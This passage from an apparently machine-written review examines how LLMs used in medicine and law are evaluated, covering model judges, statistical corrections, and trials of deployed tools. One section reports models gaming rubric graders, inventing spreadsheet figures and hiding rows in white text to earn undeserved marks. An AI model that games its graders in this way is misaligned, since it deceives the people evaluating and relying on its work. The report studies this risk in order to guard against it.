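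High scores for related models aren't enough to prove bias, because those models may be better. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) used three models to judge clinical notes written by six. Under both short and detailed instructions, Gemma 3 gave its highest score to a Gemma model and Qwen3 to a Qwen model. This looks like family preference, but the Llama judge, like the other two, put the Llama model last under both sets of instructions.

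All these judges had done well on a test that needs no experts. Dejl and Pearson had a model rewrite each note in three ways: rephrased with the same meaning, with small changes of content, and with large ones. They then checked whether scores fell as the content changed more. The judges' scores tracked the size of the changes closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 1.00, compared with 0.43 for BERTScore and 0.05 for one version of ROUGE. The test is an easy way to reject a bad method, but it can't establish that a judge will rank two good notes correctly, since judges that all passed it disagreed about which model was best.

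A judge's preference for its own model family is easiest to measure when experts grade the same responses. Krumdick and colleagues saw signs of strong self-preference when Sonnet 4.6 graded its own spreadsheets, and left that model out of one analysis. No human had graded Sonnet's work, so the size of the bias is unknown. Bokov and colleagues note a similar risk, because their judge was also a contestant and ranked itself second of eight on final reports.

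Long answers can score higher under a rubric by meeting more criteria, but a biased judge rewards length itself. Szymanski and colleagues found signs of this bias in the reasons GPT-4 gave, where it often treated more detailed answers as clearer. The dietitians and psychologists usually found less detailed answers clearer. One psychologist preferred a short answer about symptoms because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long one distressing.

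### Whether more judges help

Averaging the scores of several judges, whether models or experts, reduces only the errors they don't share. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that panels of model judges ranked near the top among the studies it collected, including a panel of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek that reached 90% agreement on the adequacy and safety of lung cancer advice.

Other panels of judges helped little. Combining judges did not make the result more valid on the 50 responses in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Williams and colleagues tested panels that improved agreement only slightly, according to Bokov and colleagues. The three-member panel in *SycoEval-EM* missed every case of avoidance.

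Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right. When Chen and colleagues replaced their legal judge with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5, the ranking of 18 models hardly changed, with correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.97 to 0.99. They take this as a sign that the rubric captures real differences in quality and not the preferences of one judge. The correlation with the human experts' rankings was lower, at 0.80. Part of that gap comes from the choice of models. The experts ranked only six, all fairly capable, while the 18 included four that scored below 20%, which any judge could place at the bottom. But the judges may also share preferences that the experts don't have.

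### When the judge's score becomes the target

Developers also use judges to train models. The model writes several responses, the judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a more reliable judge than evaluation does, because training also reinforces responses that the judge wrongly scored high.

Suppose a developer generates ten responses to each question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the chosen response's score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average. Its true quality will be above average by only 1.54 times the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. That is 0.97 standard deviations with FrontierFinance's correlation of 0.627, and 0.31 with a correlation of 0.204. In the second case, four fifths of the apparent improvement comes from the judge's error.

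Training can make this worse, because a model can learn habits that earn undeserved marks and then use them everywhere. The spreadsheets in FrontierFinance show what such habits might look like. Models given the rubrics along with the tasks often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, invented figures. One built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. Nobody had trained these models on the judge's scores, but such training would reward these tricks whenever the judge missed them.

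Training has produced mixed results. Ismail and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gunjal and colleagues in which training on weighted rubric criteria raised HealthBench scores substantially more than training on a judge's overall ratings. Because a model grades HealthBench, the comparison does not show how much of the gain physicians would recognise. Other training runs brought losses as well as gains. Lee and colleagues' small legal model raised fewer issues after training on the LEGIT score in 2025, and the developers of Cura 1T discarded an early version of their medical model in 2026.

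Ismail and colleagues argue that detailed expert criteria are harder to exploit than a single preference score. This is plausible, because a response has to contain something specific to earn each mark, but they did not train a model to test it. A developer who trains on one judge's scores should at least evaluate the result with a judge from another model family and have experts mark some of the new responses. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the experts' marks don't, the model is learning to score well with that judge without writing better responses.

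### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

A judge doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, provided that someone measures its error. Suppose a judge marks all 10,000 criteria in a benchmark and passes 80% of them. Experts then mark 400 of the criteria, chosen at random. On this sample, the judge passes 81% and the experts pass 73%, so the judge overstates by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is:

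corrected rate = judge's overall rate − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)
80% − (81% − 73%) = 72%

The precision depends on the size of the sample, n, and on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Let a be the share of the sample that only the judge passes, and b the share that only the experts pass. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

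If a is 12% and b is 4%, the overstatement is 8 points, and the margin for 400 criteria is 3.8 points. The true rate is then probably between 68% and 76%. The table compares this method with using only the experts' marks.

| Criteria marked by experts | Margin with the judge (points) | Margin with experts only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±10.9 | ±12.4 |
| 100 | ±7.7 | ±8.8 |
| 400 | ±3.8 | ±4.4 |
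| 1,600 | ±1.9 | ±2.2 |

A judge that disagrees with experts on 16% of criteria adds little precision. An estimate from 400 expert marks and the judge is about as precise as one from 525 expert marks alone. The judge helps more when disagreements are rarer. If a were 9% and b were 1%, 400 expert marks and the judge would give a margin of 3.0 points, which would take about 860 expert marks without the judge.

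In practice the margins are wider, because criteria from the same response tend to pass or fail together, so 400 criteria from 20 responses contain less information than 400 from 400 responses. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* accounts for this by grouping all the responses to one prompt when it calculates uncertainty. It also reports how far each judge's pass rate differs from each clinician's, which is the figure required for the correction, but 50 responses are too few to measure a difference of 8 points with any confidence.

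The correction applies only to the model whose responses the experts marked. Suppose a judge overstates one model's score by 8 points and overstates the score of a model from the judge's own family by 15. If it scores both at 80%, their corrected scores are 72% and 65%. A hospital comparing the two would need a sample of expert-marked responses from each, and a new sample after any training that used the judge's scores.

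The corrected figure also depends on how strictly the experts mark. If a stricter clinician had marked the sample and passed 68% of the criteria, the estimate would be 67% instead of 72%. The method corrects only the average and doesn't identify which of the judge's marks are wrong, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the judge was right to pass a particular answer about naproxen.

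## Evidence from systems in real use

A score on prepared tasks is useful to a hospital or law firm only if it predicts how well the system works for the people who use it. The woman with gout might ask a chatbot about her toe without mentioning her kidneys, and a busy doctor might not read a warning about naproxen. Researchers have therefore graded products already on the market and measured how well people perform with a model's help.

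### Legal research tools and their citations

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on three commercial tools for lawyers. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis, which makes one of the tools, had advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free".

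The researchers registered 202 legal questions in advance so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing the answers. Reviewers with legal training judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited source supported it. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support, and as incomplete if the system refused to answer or cited no authority for its claims.

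| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why one error rate isn't enough to compare the tools. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was about the same as Lexis+ AI's, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

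Checking the citations caught errors that are easy to miss. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 and linked to a real case that described the old standard. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have accepted the answer. Another reviewer, using only the written instructions, re-marked 48 responses and agreed well with the first marks (kappa 0.77).

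The percentages don't show how often lawyers encountered such errors in practice, because Magesh and colleagues included questions designed to expose weaknesses, including some with false premises. The results are also out of date, since LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the paper reached its final form.

A later randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), graded the work of law students who used such tools. Compared with students without AI, those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced better work on most tasks and about as many hallucinations. Students who used o1-preview, a general reasoning model without retrieval, also did better work but introduced more hallucinations. Because the students could correct what the tools wrote, the result doesn't show how often Vincent AI itself was wrong.

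### Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested a product with a far larger audience, Google's AI Overviews. These are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions, which come with physicians' marking criteria, and obtained 3,474 usable overviews.

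Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 marked the overviews because the researchers had no clinical training and there were 41,180 criteria to check. On a sample of HealthBench marks, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all available points | 38.2% |
| Share of points for accuracy | 54.2% |
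| Share of points for completeness | 21.6% |
| Emergencies referred with the right urgency | 94.9% |
| Contained a harmful or inaccurate claim that the criteria warned against | 22.2% |

The overviews scored low on completeness partly because of their format. They averaged 283 words, and the criteria were meant for somewhat longer chatbot answers. Someone searching for a quick answer may not need everything a physician would want in a full one.

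The last row is more worrying. It covers the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific claim to avoid, such as advice to check a drug's blood level every two weeks when it could become toxic within days. Another criterion required only that the response be free of factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews marked on it passed. Yet GPT-4.1 also marked 28% of those that passed as making a claim physicians had warned against. Either GPT-4.1 overlooks errors unless a criterion names them, or it is too quick to find the ones that are named. Physicians would have to read those overviews to determine which.

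Agnoli and colleagues also checked the citations with a program that compares each statement to the cited pages. After correcting for the program's mistakes, they estimate that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

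How well the citations supported an overview had almost no correlation with its score for accuracy and completeness (0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Errors in both measurements would weaken a real correlation, but with about 3,000 overviews even a fairly weak one should have been visible. Readers therefore can't assume that a well-cited overview is more accurate. Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training and add citations afterwards, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

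The researchers tested a live product, but the questions they used were not real searches. Some were long conversations that few people would paste into Google. The main conclusions held when the researchers used only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

### When members of the public use a model

Grading a product's answers still doesn't show how well people can use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

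| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. In the conversations, users often left out important symptoms and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. An exam that supplies the relevant facts and involves no user can't detect either problem.

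The participants weren't ill. Real patients know their symptoms firsthand but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would narrow the gap, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

A model's ability isn't always lost this way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models raised their accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and on several tests they scored close to or above the models alone. Giving a model a written biology question may be easier than deciding which of one's symptoms matter.

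Some researchers try to make test questions more like patients' messages. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six models 60 cases and asked how urgently each person needed care. Accuracy was 81.8% when the cases came in a structured exam format and 78.7% when they came as ordinary messages with free-text answers. When models answered the same kind of message by choosing a letter, accuracy was 84.4%.

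These averages are close, but natural wording changed the kind of error models made. They were more likely to underestimate urgency when a message gave few details and to overestimate it when the message included objective warning signs. Underestimating an emergency is usually much worse for the patient.

Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models received the same mental health cases from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many answered clinicians roughly as a colleague would, but gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. A benchmark written in a doctor's voice may therefore be a poor measure of the advice patients receive.

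There is still little evidence about what people do after getting a chatbot's advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of self-diagnosis and trust in chatbots relied largely on what people said they would do, not on whether they followed the advice or saw a doctor. Diaries can help show what people actually do. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients shared their conversations with models and described how the advice differed from their doctor's.

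### What clinicians ask

Questions from real users can show whether benchmarks test the right things. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of about 270 million questions that 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. A model classified about 52% of the questions as concerning clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% as concerning diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis therefore covers a small part of what clinicians want from such a tool.

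According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions, depending on specialty, were about fields other than their own. This matters for safety because clinicians are least able to spot the tool's mistakes in those fields.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use without checking whether the answers were right or helped patients. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that other researchers found serious errors in the product, such as a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

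### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

The most detailed evidence on patient care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, and the officer must read a red alert before continuing.

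*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that grading the text alone would have missed. Reviewers rated an earlier version's advice as better than neutral in 85 of 100 cases and found none of it unsafe. But officers had to press a button to get the advice, used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. When designing the next version, Penda found that if advice appeared only when the patient left for the pharmacy, the officer had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to take it back.

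Korom and colleagues then compared officers with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read records from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The researchers also reported one diagnostic error avoided for every 18.1 visits, a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that fall is 16% of the original rate, about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error by the physicians' standards. The same calculation puts treatment errors in more than half of those visits.

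Because the physicians judged written records, some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Ratings by model judges showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings, with 22% fewer treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the judge. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the study's authors work for Penda or OpenAI.

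*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at the same clinics that measured health outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
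|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI Consult even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, which matters because one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, the value for no effect. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

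Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did rate the AI group's records higher. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high. Based on these ratings alone, the study would have looked like a clear success. The higher ratings may still reflect better care, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

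### What observation gains and gives up

Systems in real use encounter questions that benchmark authors would not think to write, as well as patients who forget to mention a drug and clinicians who are in a hurry. Studying real use can also show whether anyone benefits, but the same conditions make the results harder to explain. If a patient recovers, the system's advice may have been good, the clinician may have ignored bad advice, or the illness may have passed by itself.

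Rare harms are especially hard to measure. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A benchmark's author can instead invent rare cases that could lead to harm, such as a hundred patients with failing kidneys who ask about naproxen.

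Conditions in a workplace are also hard to control. Officers in the trial's two groups shared clinics and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. Both problems would tend to hide a real benefit. Results also go out of date as products change. GPT-4o was several generations old by the time the trial appeared in 2026, and the results for AI Overviews cover three days in September. A benchmark can be rerun on each new version, but a trial of this size takes months.

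Most real questions have no reference answer either. A hospital that wants to know how often a tool is right has to ask experts to review a sample of the tool's answers, and this review has the same problems as other grading.

### Whether professionals notice the errors

Developers often say that a professional will review the model's output before anyone acts on it, but this protects the patient only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers under conditions that should have made mistakes easy to notice. Ten scientists and engineers at NASA each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, then thought aloud as they read a system's answers.

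The ten participants mixed easy questions with hard ones, and one deliberately wrote misleading questions. They compared the answers with their papers and checked numbers and equations. All of them noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the system gave a fluent explanation that mentioned reflection and refraction but not diffraction, the principle the device is named after.

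Yet only one of the ten participants set out to check whether the citations were correct. In the second half of each session, the participants worked through 34 questions based on a list of known error types, and more of them found fabricated citation details (eight according to the paper's table, but only five according to its text). They were also looking at the answers for a second time, which may explain part of the increase. They found the questions tiring, which suggests that few people would work through the full list every day.

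The system ran on Mixtral, a small model that was old even then, so its error rate is weak evidence about current products. Reviewers may still miss such errors in newer systems, because a plausible citation gives a reader no reason to look it up.

A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer and sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after seeing the model's answer and sources.

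The danger lay in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong:

| Physician's view of the sources | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The physicians resisted bad advice well unless it seemed to have evidence behind it. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing both to see support in a source and to change their answer. Showing physicians the same wrong answers with and without citations, in random order, would separate the two explanations.

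These physicians also had help they might not have at work. They committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which made any conflict obvious, and they had to judge every source as part of the study. A doctor who consults a tool first has no earlier answer to compare with the tool's and may not open the sources at all.

In the Kenyan trial, a panel of experts examined 1,000 red alerts from real visits and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At most 82 of those 232 alerts could have been neutral or unsafe, so the officers ignored at least 150 that the panel considered good. In this setting, officers ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than the few bad alerts, though a single bad alert could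 do more harm.

The panel thought only 28.4% of the officers' decisions to follow or ignore the alerts were justified. But the panel wasn't present at the visits, and an officer may have known, without recording it, that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried a drug. Visits also lasted a median of only 11 minutes, whereas GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a piece of work. An expert would therefore probably catch fewer errors while seeing patients than in a grading study.
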